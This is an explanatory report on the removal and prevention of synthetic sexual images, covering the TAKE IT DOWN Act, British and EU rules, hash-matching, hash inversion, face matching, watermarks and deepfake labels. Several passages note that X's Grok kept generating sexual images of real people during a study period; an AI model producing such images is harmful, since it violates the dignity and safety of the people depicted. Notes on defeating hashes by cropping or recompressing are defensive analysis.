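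Shortly before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 large companies, including Alphabet, Meta, TikTok and X. According to The Record, he suggested letting people start a removal request from the image itself and called for giving them a tracking number for each request. He also encouraged the companies to share digital fingerprints of removed images so that other platforms can recognise them.

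Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* reports that its journalists checked 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the law's deadline and found some way to report synthetic images on every one except Apple's App Store. Some forms were hard to find or use. Bluesky appeared to accept reports only from people with an account, and Snapchat's app had no option for synthetic images. Indicator also cites a student's review which found that advertisements for paid removal services can push the free forms down the search results.

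Neither Indicator nor Harlan and colleagues tested whether a platform would remove an image after a report. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the X experiment since the duty took effect, so there is no good measure of how much faster removal has become.

### Enforcement since May

In the week of the deadline, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that run nudifiers. It wrote that the companies appear to be breaking the law because they offer no way to request that images be removed from their platforms. It urged them to comply immediately but said this was not a formal finding.

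A removal form on a nudifier would do little for Elena. Mark downloaded the image and posted it elsewhere, so she would have no link to report, and deleting the nudifier's copy would not affect his. The legal theory may not hold either, because Harlan and colleagues find the Act unclear about companies that build tools for making these images but do not host users' posts. The letters could still be useful if they give the FTC grounds to sue operators who ignore them, since companies that profit from undressing strangers are unlikely to handle complaints properly.

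As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of an FTC case against any platform under the Act. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still explaining to victims how to report platforms that miss the 48-hour limit. Six months is a short time for a federal investigation, but advocates expected from the start that strong compliance would take lawsuits, according to Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026). Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that she expects uneven enforcement, with little consequence for platforms close to the administration, particularly X.

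### The British and European rules

Britain has adopted the same 48-hour limit as the US. Harlan and colleagues describe an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that contains it, and by October *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) described the rule as newly enacted. Britain has also made it a crime to create such an image, which the US Act does not, so British law can apply to someone like Mark before he posts anything.

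The European Union has no fixed deadline for removal. Its main law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, requires them to let anyone report suspected illegal content (Article 16) and to give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", expert organisations that national regulators have approved (Article 22). *There is literally zero funding* (2026), an interview study with trusted flaggers, suggests that this status doesn't guarantee removal. One participant had reported content as illegal under specific laws, and the platforms replied that it did not break their terms of service. The participants worked on many kinds of illegal content, so their experience may not be typical for sexual images.

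EU law requires platforms to publish figures on what they remove, but the figures are unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares the companies' own reports with what they entered in the EU's public database. For removals that began with a report from outside, the two sources often differed by a factor of ten or more. Snapchat and LinkedIn had far more of these removals in the database than in their reports, while Pinterest and YouTube had far fewer. The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't require American platforms to publish figures, and even if it did, the unreliable European figures would make any comparison of removal rates guesswork.

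The EU's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms, which must assess and reduce risks such as gender-based violence. The European Commission opened an investigation of X under these rules in early 2026 over sexual images generated by Grok. Fontana and colleagues found that Grok kept producing them throughout the period they studied, from 19 February to 27 March.

### What faster removal does to exposure

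A removal deadline can shorten only part of the time that an image spends online. The image stays up until the victim finds it and then until the platform deletes it:

days online = days until she reports it + days until the platform removes it

The 48-hour limit applies only to the second part. Suppose a platform used to take 21 days to act on a report and now takes two.

| Days before the victim reports it | Days online with 21-day removal | Days online with 2-day removal | Reduction |
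|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 3 | 86% |
| 30 | 51 | 32 | 37% |
| 180 | 201 | 182 | 9% |

The new limit helps a victim a great deal if she hears about the image the next day, very little if she discovers it after six months, and not at all if she never finds it. Cutting the limit from 48 hours to 24 would shorten exposure by one day in every row of the table, so anything that helps victims find images sooner could reduce exposure more.

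Two days may also be too long on a fast-moving social network. Li and colleagues cite research showing that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours and that popular hashtags fade after 17 hours. Many of a post's viewers may have seen it before the deadline, and any of them can save a copy. Quick removal would prevent more views on a searchable pornographic site, where strangers may keep finding a picture for years, but the operators of those sites have the least reason to comply.

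The deadline also does not limit how often Mark can post pictures of Elena. If he makes a new one every month, she has to file 12 requests a year, and the rule on identical copies does not help because each picture is new. Harlan and colleagues warn that perpetrators who notice a victim's efforts to remove images can quickly produce and post new versions. If that happens often, removal might increase the number of times images appear, but no study seems to have measured this.

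Removal requests are particularly weak where people can generate the images publicly. After X removes an image of Elena, the user who made it could ask Grok for another in the same conversation, unless Grok's safeguards block the request. Elena would then need to find and report the new image.

Li argues, similarly to Hindi, that the Act may correct platforms' failure to respond, but victims still have to search for the images, document them, report them and start again when the images reappear on a new site.

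Support organisations can take over some of this work. Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline and the US Cyber Civil Rights Initiative both contact platforms on victims' behalf, but they can only help victims who know about them. Of the seven platforms Harlan and colleagues examined, four referred people to the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, and X listed no support organisation.

### Sites that ignore requests

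Some operators don't answer takedown requests, as seems to be the case at Website A, the forum that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied. The FTC could fine such a site, but only if it could identify the operator and collect the money. Shultz and colleagues argue that a sexual deepfake of an identifiable politician already violates the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, but that regulators can rarely enforce it against operators outside the EU.

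Search engines are easier to reach, and they can de-index a page, or remove it from their results. The image stays online, so the victim's exposure doesn't change by this measure, but fewer people are likely to find it. Google has a request form that covers fake sexual images.

To see what search results still showed, Shultz and colleagues used a Google tool to search 200 sites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) between 26 and 30 September 2026. The sites were known for synthetic sexual images, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photographs of women in public life. The search linked 50 MEPs to such material, 46 of them women. One person can appear in several rows of the table.

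| What the search returned | MEPs |
|---|---|
| A live sexual fake of the MEP | 8 |
| A page with the MEP's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudifier | 22 |
| A named page, source pictures or a request for images | 11 |
| A result whose content has gone or may never have existed | 37 |
| A result from a domain that had been taken down, for example by seizure | 26 |

Shultz and colleagues summarise this as about one in six women MEPs being depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Only eight women, about 3% of the women in the Parliament, have a live fake. This count is probably too low, since a search by name misses any picture posted without one.

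Search engines were slow to drop pages from seized sites. Ten names still returned pages from CFAKE nearly four months after American agents seized it. Ten names returned pages from the domains seized in New York about two weeks after the Manhattan District Attorney announced that operation. These links no longer lead to the images, but the search results still do harm by tying women's names to pornographic sites. The study doesn't show how often people see such results, because the researchers searched only within the 200 sites. In an ordinary search for an MEP, thousands of news articles might push these results far down the list.

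European law lets people ask search engines to remove results, but each request covers only one person and one web address. Shultz and colleagues recommend that search engines drop every result for a domain once authorities have seized it. This looks like one of the easier improvements to make. A single action would cover everyone named on a seized site, with little risk of removing lawful material because the authorities have already taken the site down.

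### False and abusive requests

The features that make the 48-hour rule useful to Elena could also help someone silence a critic or a competitor. Harlan and colleagues report that the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against image-based abuse, objects that the Act has no safeguards against false complaints. The group also objects that the Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, so the person who posted it may have no remedy. Pfefferkorn told Indicator that the result is a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She worries most about trans people, sex workers whose images are consensual, and political speech that the administration dislikes. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the bill for himself too.

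The penalties give platforms a reason to delete lawful posts. If the FTC fined every violation at the maximum rate, refusing a request that a platform thinks has only a 1% chance of being valid would cost it about $530 on average. Deleting the post would cost almost nothing, and few posts are worth $530 to a platform. In practice, the expected fine is far lower because the FTC has not yet brought a case, which weakens the incentive both to delete lawful posts and to help victims.

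The X experiment also shows that a false claimant may need little to get an image removed. Li and colleagues filed their copyright claims under the names of fictitious women with randomly generated addresses, and X removed all 25 images. In an earlier test, X rejected a shorter version of the claim until the researchers added more information.

Harlan and colleagues reply that platforms should still remove an image as soon as someone declares that it shows her without her consent, then check the claim and restore the image if it was false. They argue that leaving real abuse online does far more harm than temporarily hiding a lawful picture. This argument is persuasive for most individual posts, but it depends on a working appeals process, which the Act does not require. Delay can also do harm, since a political post may lose its audience within days and a sex worker may lose income while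 her account is under review.

Stricter identity checks would stop some impostors, but they would also deter victims, who may not want to send an official document to a company hosting their images. Branum (2025), in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law*, asks platforms to be more open about how they handle complaints and to use the data to make fewer mistakes. She argues that abusive requests threaten the law's credibility as well as lawful speech.

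Platforms would help settle the disagreement by publishing how many requests they receive, how many they reject and how many removals they later reverse. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* calls on them to include these requests in their transparency reports voluntarily. Until they do, neither side can show how common false requests are or how often genuine ones fail.

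## Can hash-matching stop an image from coming back?

A removal request covers one copy at one address, and the person depicted has to find the next copy themselves. Hash-matching can find copies for them. A company stores a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of an image it has agreed to block and compares it with the hash of each new upload. The company doesn't need to keep the image or have anyone look at it again. If the comparison happens before an upload goes live, a matching copy never appears on the site.

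Hash-matching gives good protection against re-posting on the sites that use it, but almost none against someone making a new picture of Elena, because the new picture has a different hash.

### Exact and perceptual hashes

A cryptographic hash matches only identical files. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) explain in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* that even a slight change to an image changes the whole hash. Mark could therefore defeat the check by saving his picture again at a lower quality. Perceptual hashes tolerate such changes because images that look alike get the same hash or a similar one.

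Facebook released a perceptual hash called PDQ in 2019. The software averages small blocks of the image to make a coarse version, then applies a mathematical transform that describes the coarse version as a mixture of patterns of light and dark. The result is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. Each number above the median becomes a 1 and the rest become 0, giving a 256-bit hash.

To compare two images, a platform counts the bits that differ between their hashes. Unrelated images differ by 128 of 256 bits on average, since each bit has an even chance of matching. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019) recommends treating a difference of 30 bits or fewer as a confident match.

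Suppose Elena registers the hash of Mark's picture and a platform then receives these uploads:

| Upload | Bits that differ, out of 256 | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| The picture, saved at lower quality | About 2 | Yes |
| The picture, resized | 6 (assumed) | Yes |
| The picture, cropped | About 83 | No |
| The picture with a border added | About 101 | No |
| An unrelated photograph | About 128 | No |
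| A new synthetic image of Elena, made from another photo | About 128 | No |

*Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) reports the average figures used here for recompressed, cropped and bordered copies. The figure for resized copies is an assumption, but it should be small because PDQ first reduces every image to the same coarse grid. Cropping and borders change the hash more because they move the image's contents to different places on that grid. The effect of cropping depends on how much someone cuts off, and the closest cropped copy in the test differed by only 6 bits.

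A platform could catch more cropped copies by raising the threshold, but it would eventually block harmless pictures too. The same study compared each photograph in a collection of about a million with 50 others, and the closest unrelated pair differed by 52 bits, so a threshold of 30 produced no false matches. At 83, the platform would catch about half of the cropped copies. But if the differences between unrelated images follow a bell curve with the spread the study measured, about two unrelated pairs in 100 million would also match. If the platform compared each upload with two million registered hashes, about one harmless upload in 25 would match something. The true rate is probably higher, because real photographs resemble each other more often than a bell curve predicts.

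In the last row of the table, Mark starts from a different photo. If he puts the same wedding photo through a nudifier twice, the two results share a face, a pose and a background, so their hashes could differ by far fewer than 128 bits. Nobody seems to have measured this difference. A threshold loose enough to catch the second result might also block the wedding photo.

Hash-matching protects videos less well than images. According to *Google Partners with StopNCII.org to Combat Non-Consensual Imagery* (2025), StopNCII, the main hash-sharing service for adults, uses PDQ for images but MD5 for videos. MD5 matches only identical files, so trimming a second from a video is enough to avoid a match.

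### From the victim's phone to the platforms

The British charity SWGfL, which runs the Revenge Porn Helpline, also runs StopNCII. *How StopNCII.org Works* describes the procedure. A user selects the picture on their phone, which computes the hash, and only the hash leaves the phone. The user receives a case number and a PIN to check on the case or withdraw it. Participating companies periodically search their services for matches and remove a matching image only if it breaks their own rules on intimate images.

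Victims can register an image before anyone posts it. If a former partner threatens to publish a real photo, the woman can register it the same evening. Hawkes and colleagues consider such services particularly useful against sexual extortion, where a criminal threatens to publish pictures unless the victim pays.

The procedure works less well for synthetic images. *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, the service's home page, lists still having the image as a condition of use. Elena can't register a picture she has never seen, and if Mark is only threatening to make one, there is nothing to register. Once it is online, she has to save a copy to register it. The many victims who don't know that synthetic images of them exist can't use the service.

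Some victims of real images have the same problem. In STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, a campaigner called Zoe describes women who suspect they were drugged, raped and filmed, and who now search the internet for pictures they have never had.

By November 2025, StopNCII held hashes of 2 million images, 97% more than a year earlier, and had supported more than 785,000 cases, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). Hashes alone can't show how many of the images are synthetic.

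Google announced in September 2025 that it would join, and Bluesky followed that November. Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* explains that platforms that check uploads in real time can block a picture before anyone sees it, while others remove it afterwards.

A similar American service, Take It Down, handles images of people under 18. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs it, and it is separate from the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Hawkes and colleagues found that it uses PDQ and that in 2023 it received more than 48,000 reports, which produced 89,000 hashes. Its partners include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and OnlyFans.

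Neither service can remove anything from a site that hasn't joined. A forum like Website A, which appears to ignore removal requests, has no reason to check hashes voluntarily. Pictures in end-to-end encrypted chats are mostly out of reach too.

### How much could it prevent for one victim?

Once a victim has registered her images, three things determine how many later appearances hash-matching can block:

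share blocked = r × c × m

Here r is the share of appearances that are re-postings, c is the share of those that happen on participating services, and m is the share of those that stay similar enough to match. Suppose that 60% of Elena's later appearances are re-postings, that half of these are on participating services and that 80% of the copies there match. Hash-matching would then block

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24%

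of them. If every site in the world joined, the figure would double to 48%. Even with perfect matching as well, it could not exceed 60%, because the other 40% are new images. These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have measured r for synthetic images. It is probably high when a stranger has copied one picture to many sites, and low for someone like Mark who enjoys making new ones.

For the copies it blocks, hash-matching reduces exposure much more than a removal deadline does. If Elena would have taken 180 days to discover a copy, blocking it spares her the 182 days it would have been online under the 48-hour rule.

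### Britain makes the check compulsory

In the UK, companies used to decide for themselves whether to check intimate images against a hash database. In May, Ofcom, the communications regulator, added hash-matching for these images to the codes of practice that companies follow to comply with the Online Safety Act (*Statement*, 2026). The measure took effect on 30 September and covers synthetic images. A company without hash-matching must prove that it limits the spread of these images by equally effective means, and it faces a fine of up to 10% of its global revenue if it breaks its legal duties (Ofcom, September 2026).

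Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) applies the measure to pornographic sites, file-sharing services and any service with more than 700,000 monthly UK users, provided the service has a high risk of intimate image abuse. It also covers large services with a medium risk. A small forum that isn't mainly pornographic could fall outside the measure. A parallel measure covers the large general search engines.

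Companies must check the images already on their services as well as new uploads. They must also add the hashes of any intimate images they learn about to the databases they use. Other companies that use the same database would then receive the hash, so one successful removal request could also provide protection on their services.

The code lets each company set its own matching threshold, but asks it to balance missed copies against false matches, record its reasons in writing and review the balance every six months. A human moderator has to review the first match with any "unverified" hash, meaning one that nobody had confirmed as intimate image abuse when it entered the database. StopNCII's hashes are presumably unverified at first, because they come from victims' devices. The review guards against someone registering a lawful picture, such as an embarrassing photo of a politician, to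 get it blocked. After that first review, the company can remove further copies automatically if it trusts its system enough.

In its statement to Parliament (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2026), the government promises that identified content will be "effectively prevented from reappearing". That could become true for copies of the same file on services that comply. Beyond that, the promise is too strong, because the measure covers only publicly shared content. It would presumably not cover a picture in a private group of Elena's colleagues, although Ofcom has named instant messaging as a high-risk sector alongside pornography.

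Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reports that by 26 October Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult sites, which it has not named. Several services were adopting StopNCII, while several others had blocked visitors from the UK instead.

Like de-indexing, blocking British visitors makes it less likely that people a British victim knows will come across the image, but the image stays online, and visitors who hide their location can still reach it.

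The Crime and Policing Act, which became law before Ofcom's measure took effect, goes further by requiring platforms to remove the same or substantially the same content after a report. Mortimer writes that it also makes hashing and hash-sharing compulsory and creates a national register of confirmed images. The register might eventually help with sites that refuse to cooperate. One version of it, in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), would have had a regulator work with internet providers to block access to registered images. The Act, as Mortimer describes it, calls for an evaluation of how best to remove them.

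### Matching the face instead of the file

Any new synthetic image of Elena has to look like her to be of use to Mark, so a face-recognition system could help detect it. The system would convert Elena's face into a list of numbers, do the same for each face in new uploads, and flag sexual images where the two lists were close. Unlike PDQ, it could catch an image that nobody had seen before.

False matches would be a serious problem for a system that compares faces. Suppose it wrongly matches one pair of different faces in a million, and 10,000 victims have registered. Each new face would then have about a 1% chance of wrongly matching one of them. A pornographic site that receives 50,000 images a day would get about 500 false alerts daily. If 20 of the day's images did show registered victims, 96% of the alerts would be wrong. The errors would also fall repeatedly on the same people, because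 an adult performer who resembles a registered victim would trigger an alert nearly every time she posted.

Even a correct match doesn't show whether the woman agreed to the picture. If an adult performer registered after a former partner published private photos, the system would also flag her lawful work.

Face recognition would also require analysing the faces of everyone in the images checked and storing a database of victims' faces. Hawkes and colleagues cite research showing that software sold as a hash-matching tool could secretly contain face recognition. A government could use the same scanning system to find a particular dissident. Apple dropped a plan to check photos bound for its cloud storage against known child abuse images after privacy groups objected that a government could pressure it to add other images to the list.

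Letting victims run the searches themselves would avoid scanning every upload. But Mark could also use a tool that finds sexual images from an ordinary portrait, to look for pictures of Elena that he hadn't made. The operator would have to confirm that each user was searching for her own face, and identity checks would deter some victims here too. It might still be worth testing a limited version that lets verified victims register their faces, checks only sexual images on high-risk sites, and has a person review each match before anything is removed.

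### Can a hash reveal the picture?

StopNCII's promise of privacy depends on the hash revealing nothing useful about the image. Hawkes and colleagues tested this on PDQ and three other perceptual hashes, including Apple's and Microsoft's. They trained an image generator on 1,000 celebrity portraits paired with their hashes, then used it to reconstruct portraits from new hashes. The training took about 86 hours on a graphics card from 2015. The reconstructions often had roughly the right hair, face shape and background.

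The reconstructions' similarity scores are less alarming than the pictures. For PDQ, the reconstruction's hash agreed with the original's on an average of 54.8% of bits. Two unrelated images would agree on about 50%, although the researchers interpret that score as recovering half of the image's features. The best reconstruction reached 69.5%, which is still 78 bits away from the original and far outside the matching threshold. Other measures gave higher scores, but the test used only portraits, which resemble each other anyway, and the study gives no score for unrelated portraits as a comparison.

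The study shows that a leaked PDQ hash could give hints about a person's appearance, but not that someone could recover a recognisable nude from it. An attacker with better hardware and more training images might recover more. A leaked database would also let anyone who already had a picture compute its hash and find out whether the woman shown had reported it.

NCMEC tells young users of its service that nobody can recreate images from the hashes. Hawkes and colleagues wrote to the organisation twice in 2023 to say this was wrong, but received no reply.

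The researchers propose private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the items their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. A platform would learn a victim's hash only if it already had a matching image. Existing versions are too slow for companies with billions of images, so the researchers planned to develop one that uses a third party such as NCMEC. Until then, they advise people to register an image only if it is already online or they have serious reason to expect someone to post it. For Elena, whose picture is on a public site under her name, the risk from a leaked hash is small compared with the benefit of registering it.

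### Matches, blocks and victims

Victims have submitted 2 million images to StopNCII, but the announcement gives no figure for how many copies the participating companies found or blocked. A related service for known child sexual abuse images publishes its match counts. According to the IWF's *Image Intercept*, a page from the British charity that runs the service, companies checked 12,607,541 files in 2025 and found 16,339 matches, or about one in 770. People clearly re-post known files, and software can catch them. But the rate depends on which companies use the service, and the number of matches doesn't measure how many children were involved, because one file can match many times.

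The Revenge Porn Helpline's figures come a little closer to measuring recurrence. The helpline reported 20,841 images for people who came to it in 2025 and another 4,165 for cases that had started earlier, so about one image in six involved someone who had already asked for help in a previous year. Some of these may be re-postings and others old copies that staff found late. Nearly all were probably real photographs, since the helpline received so few reports of synthetic ones.

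Ofcom expects its measure to "materially reduce" how much intimate image abuse appears on the services it covers, and says existing evidence suggests that hash-matching is effective at detecting such images. However, nobody seems to have measured whether detecting copies reduces how often each victim's images reappear.

The British rules may not produce that evidence either. In a House of Lords debate published by Westminster Brief, Baroness Owen, who campaigned for the new duties, complained that Ofcom judges whether companies have suitable systems, not what happens to individual victims. She wanted companies to publish their average removal times. The minister replied that this would encourage them to remove lawful images too quickly, and that Ofcom could already request the information.

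SWGfL could collect much of the missing evidence. Each StopNCII case groups one victim's hashes under a single number. If participating companies reported the date of every match, the charity could calculate how often people try to re-post each victim's images without seeing the images or contacting her. Each new member's first scan would also show how many copies were already on its platform. These counts would not include re-creations, so if Mark stopped re-posting his old picture of Elena and began making new ones, her count would fall even though the abuse had continued.

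## Do watermarks and provenance records protect victims?

Hash-matching can't recognise a picture that nobody has registered, so it misses each new image Mark makes of Elena. If the tool he uses marked every image it produced, platforms could recognise new pictures too. The EU and California now require many AI companies to add such marks.

A watermark or provenance record can protect Elena only if the tool adds it, it survives until someone posts the image, and the platform checks for it. Most nudifiers don't add one, and knowing that the image is fake removes only part of the harm.

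### Signed records and invisible watermarks

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which draws on projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. A tool that follows the standard writes a short record, called a manifest, of how it made the image, for example that an AI model generated it. It ties the record to the file with a cryptographic hash and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can then check who signed the record and whether it has changed since. Cameras can sign pictures too, and according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Leica's M11-P became the first consumer model to do so in October 2023.

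*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) explains that the standard for signed provenance records lets a checker detect changes to the record and to most, but not all, of the file. The standard was never meant to establish whether a picture is authentic. If a company signs a false record, the signature is still valid.

An invisible watermark is embedded in the image itself. With SynthID, Google DeepMind's system, one program makes tiny changes to the finished image and another checks for them later. The mark can carry a small amount of data, which Google can adapt to different models and users. Detection is statistical, so the operator has to decide how strong a signal counts as a match and when to give no answer.

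| What happens to the image | Signed record | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the file unchanged | Survives | Survives |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost | Can survive |
| Someone saves it again in compressed form | Usually lost | Can survive |
| Someone uploads it to a social network | Lost on most | Can survive |

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends using both, because a surviving watermark can lead a checker back to a fuller record stored elsewhere.

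*SynthID-Image* (2025) reports that its watermark survived a wide range of alterations better than earlier watermarks did. Public detectors did less well when journalists and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies in August 2026 for Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven companies appeared to have no public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator. The detectors may have missed images because the generators added no mark, the marks were lost or the detectors were too cautious.

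### Tools that have no reason to mark

The operator of Mark's nudifier gains nothing by making its pictures traceable, and neither does a producer who runs an open-weight model on his own computer, where no company controls what happens to the output. Some nudifiers stamp their pictures "fake", and some captions say the picture isn't really of the woman named, but neither helps a platform that scans for standard marks.

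Ding and Suresh made a broader version of this criticism in 2025, directed at *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4), a 2024 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Besides general advice on labelling, the institute listed five technical measures against sexual images: filtering training data, filtering users' inputs, filtering outputs, hashing confirmed images and tracking provenance.

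Ding and Suresh argue that these measures mostly suit large companies' models. Keyword filters, for example, check typed requests, but a nudifier's user only uploads a photo. They also argue that the institute assumes a trustworthy tool and a malicious user, whereas developers build nudifiers for abuse.

They also object that the institute treats adults and children together. The main study it cites on filtering training data used Microsoft's PhotoDNA software to search for known illegal images of children. The police have no such collection for adults, though StopNCII's hashes now partly fill the gap.

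The criticism of the institute's focus on corporate models applies well to nudifiers but less well to the abuse as a whole. Fontana and colleagues found their cases on Grok, which belongs to a large company and takes typed requests. Marks and filters on corporate models could therefore matter for an important share of the images, though nobody has measured that share.

### Marks that platforms don't read

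Platforms often fail to label AI-made images, even those made with large companies' tools. For Indicator's *Tech platforms fail to label AI content*, published in October 2025, reporters put 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on five platforms, which labelled only 169 of them. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram 15 of 105. Results also varied with the tool and the device used for the upload. Meta, which sits on C2PA's steering committee, did not seem to attach C2PA's signed provenance records to its own AI images.

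The same audit also shows that the system can work. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026).

These tests used ordinary content that nobody was trying to disguise, so they probably overstate how much abuse platforms would catch. If a fifth of the synthetic sexual images on a platform came from tools like the ones Indicator tested, the platform would recognise about 13% of all such images at LinkedIn's rate and about 3% at Instagram's.

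A moderator can infer little from a missing mark. Suppose users upload 1,000 sexual images, 100 of them synthetic, and 50 of the synthetic ones carry a mark. The platform can identify those 50, but the other 50 are among the 950 unmarked images and make up about 5% of them. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that platforms could treat a missing record as suspicious only if nearly all content carried one, including real photographs. That is a long way off, and the operators of a site devoted to this abuse would have no reason to check.

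### Does it help to know that the image is fake?

Some of the harm depends on people believing the images are real. Flynn and colleagues interviewed a woman they call Taylor, who found synthetic images of herself on a fake OnlyFans page. One of her managers had followed the page, and when she told him it was fake, he said he had thought it was her "side hustle". Another woman, Stella, didn't want to explain the images to a male police officer and didn't know how the police could tell that they weren't of her. The man who sent them had told her that nobody else would know either. Flynn and colleagues identify having to prove that the images are fake as a harm specific to synthetic images, and a reliable watermark could make this proof easier.

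However, much of the harm remains even when everyone knows an image is fake. Ding and Suresh support this with a survey of a representative sample of American adults, described in Kugler and Pace's *Deepfake Privacy* (2021). Labels made non-sexual deepfakes seem substantially less wrong to respondents, but not sexual ones. This suggests that people object to the sexual use of someone's likeness whether or not it fools anyone. Kugler and Pace conclude that US courts should treat bans on sexual deepfakes like bans on publishing real intimate images without consent, instead of relying on defamation law, which deals with false statements.

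A label may not even correct the false belief. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with non-sexual videos. In the first two, a fictional local official appeared to admit taking a bribe, and in the third, a fictional vegan influencer appeared to admit eating meat. Some participants read beforehand that the video was a deepfake. In the control version, noise covered the confession. The table shows how many participants believed the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

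| Experiment | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, specific warning | Warned and believed it was fake | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: bribe | Not tested | 53% | 54% | 12% |
| 2: bribe | 86% | 47% | 45%* | 10% |
| 3: eating meat | 88% | 56% | 50% | Not tested |

*Includes people who saw only a general warning that deepfakes exist.

In the second experiment, the specific warning removed about half of the video's influence, lowering the share by 39 of the 76 points that separated the unwarned group from the control. But about half of the people who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it. They may have treated it as part of a story they had to judge, since the characters were fictional and participants knew almost nothing else about them. Elena's colleagues know her, so a label might persuade them more easily.

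A label on a social network could persuade viewers less than a warning in an experiment, because it is easier to miss. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, participants saw the warning on its own for at least five seconds before the video, and it had only a modest effect. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a study in which fake clips reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected they were fake.

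No published experiment appears to have tested whether a label changes how viewers treat the woman in a sexual image, or how she feels. The closest recent work, by Eaton et al. (2025), varied the victim's gender and race. Participants in three countries judged men less harmed than women, and Black women less harmed than white or Asian women, prejudices that a label would not address.

Visible labels might weaken a victim's legal position. The TAKE IT DOWN Act excludes obviously fake images, so a producer could argue that it doesn't cover a picture with a large "FAKE" stamp.

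Labels can also be wrong. When Clark and Lewandowsky told people that a real video was a deepfake, many came to think it might be. A false label on a real recording of a sexual assault could lead people to dismiss the evidence. An abuser could also exploit people's doubt about whether videos are real by claiming that a genuine one is synthetic.

### Tracing, evidence and screening

Ding and Suresh accept the best argument for marks, which is that they may help with accountability and moderation even though they don't remove the harm. If the picture of Elena carried a mark identifying the nudifier, police would know which company to ask for records. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) describes how a service could keep records linking each image to the account that made it, so that a victim's report would lead to a person. The method raises privacy concerns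 because the service would log everyone's images. It also needs the cooperation of a company that may be in another country, and it fails when someone runs an open tool at home.

Marks could also support a court case. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* predicts they will become important evidence in investigations and litigation. A signed record would be strong evidence that a particular company's tool made an image, so the victim wouldn't have to prove it is synthetic. But it wouldn't show who requested the image unless the company kept account records. In Strahler's case, police learned more by searching his phone, where they found the tools and evidence of other victims.

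Watermarks and provenance records may do most to reduce recurrence when platforms use them to screen uploads. A platform could hold back any sexual image with an AI mark until a moderator has reviewed it. Unlike hash-matching, this would work on newly made images. The mark doesn't show whether the person is real or consented, so the moderator would also have to identify images of invented people and adult performers' own AI work. A platform that bans all AI-made sexual content could skip that step.

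Determined producers would switch to tools that don't add marks. But several perpetrators whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed described acting on impulse, and one had searched Google and used a tool from the results. Such people might not think about marks. Screening would catch their images if the tool they found added one, so the protection depends largely on whether the law can make ordinary tools add marks.

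### The new marking duties

Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the market had until 2 December. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A European Commission code of practice, published in June, explains how to comply. Signing is voluntary, and 82 providers had signed the section on marking by the time of Indicator's August test.

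The watermarking duty is unlikely to affect Mark's nudifier in practice. The EU banned such tools on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, and an operator who ignores that ban won't worry about a smaller fine for missing watermarks.

People who use AI to make deepfakes must also disclose that the content is artificial, unless they act privately. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* gives a person who generates deepfakes and spreads them on social media as an example of private use. Mark would therefore have no duty under the AI Act to label his picture of Elena, although other laws may forbid him to post it. heise's *AI Transparency* reports that draft guidelines from May made an exception for content that can influence political opinion. Someone posting a sexual fake of a politician might therefore have to label it, but the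 exception would not cover a fake of a physiotherapist.

Companies that just pass on other people's content have no marking duty under this part of the Act either. The Commission's guidelines only encourage them to preserve existing marks, according to the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*.

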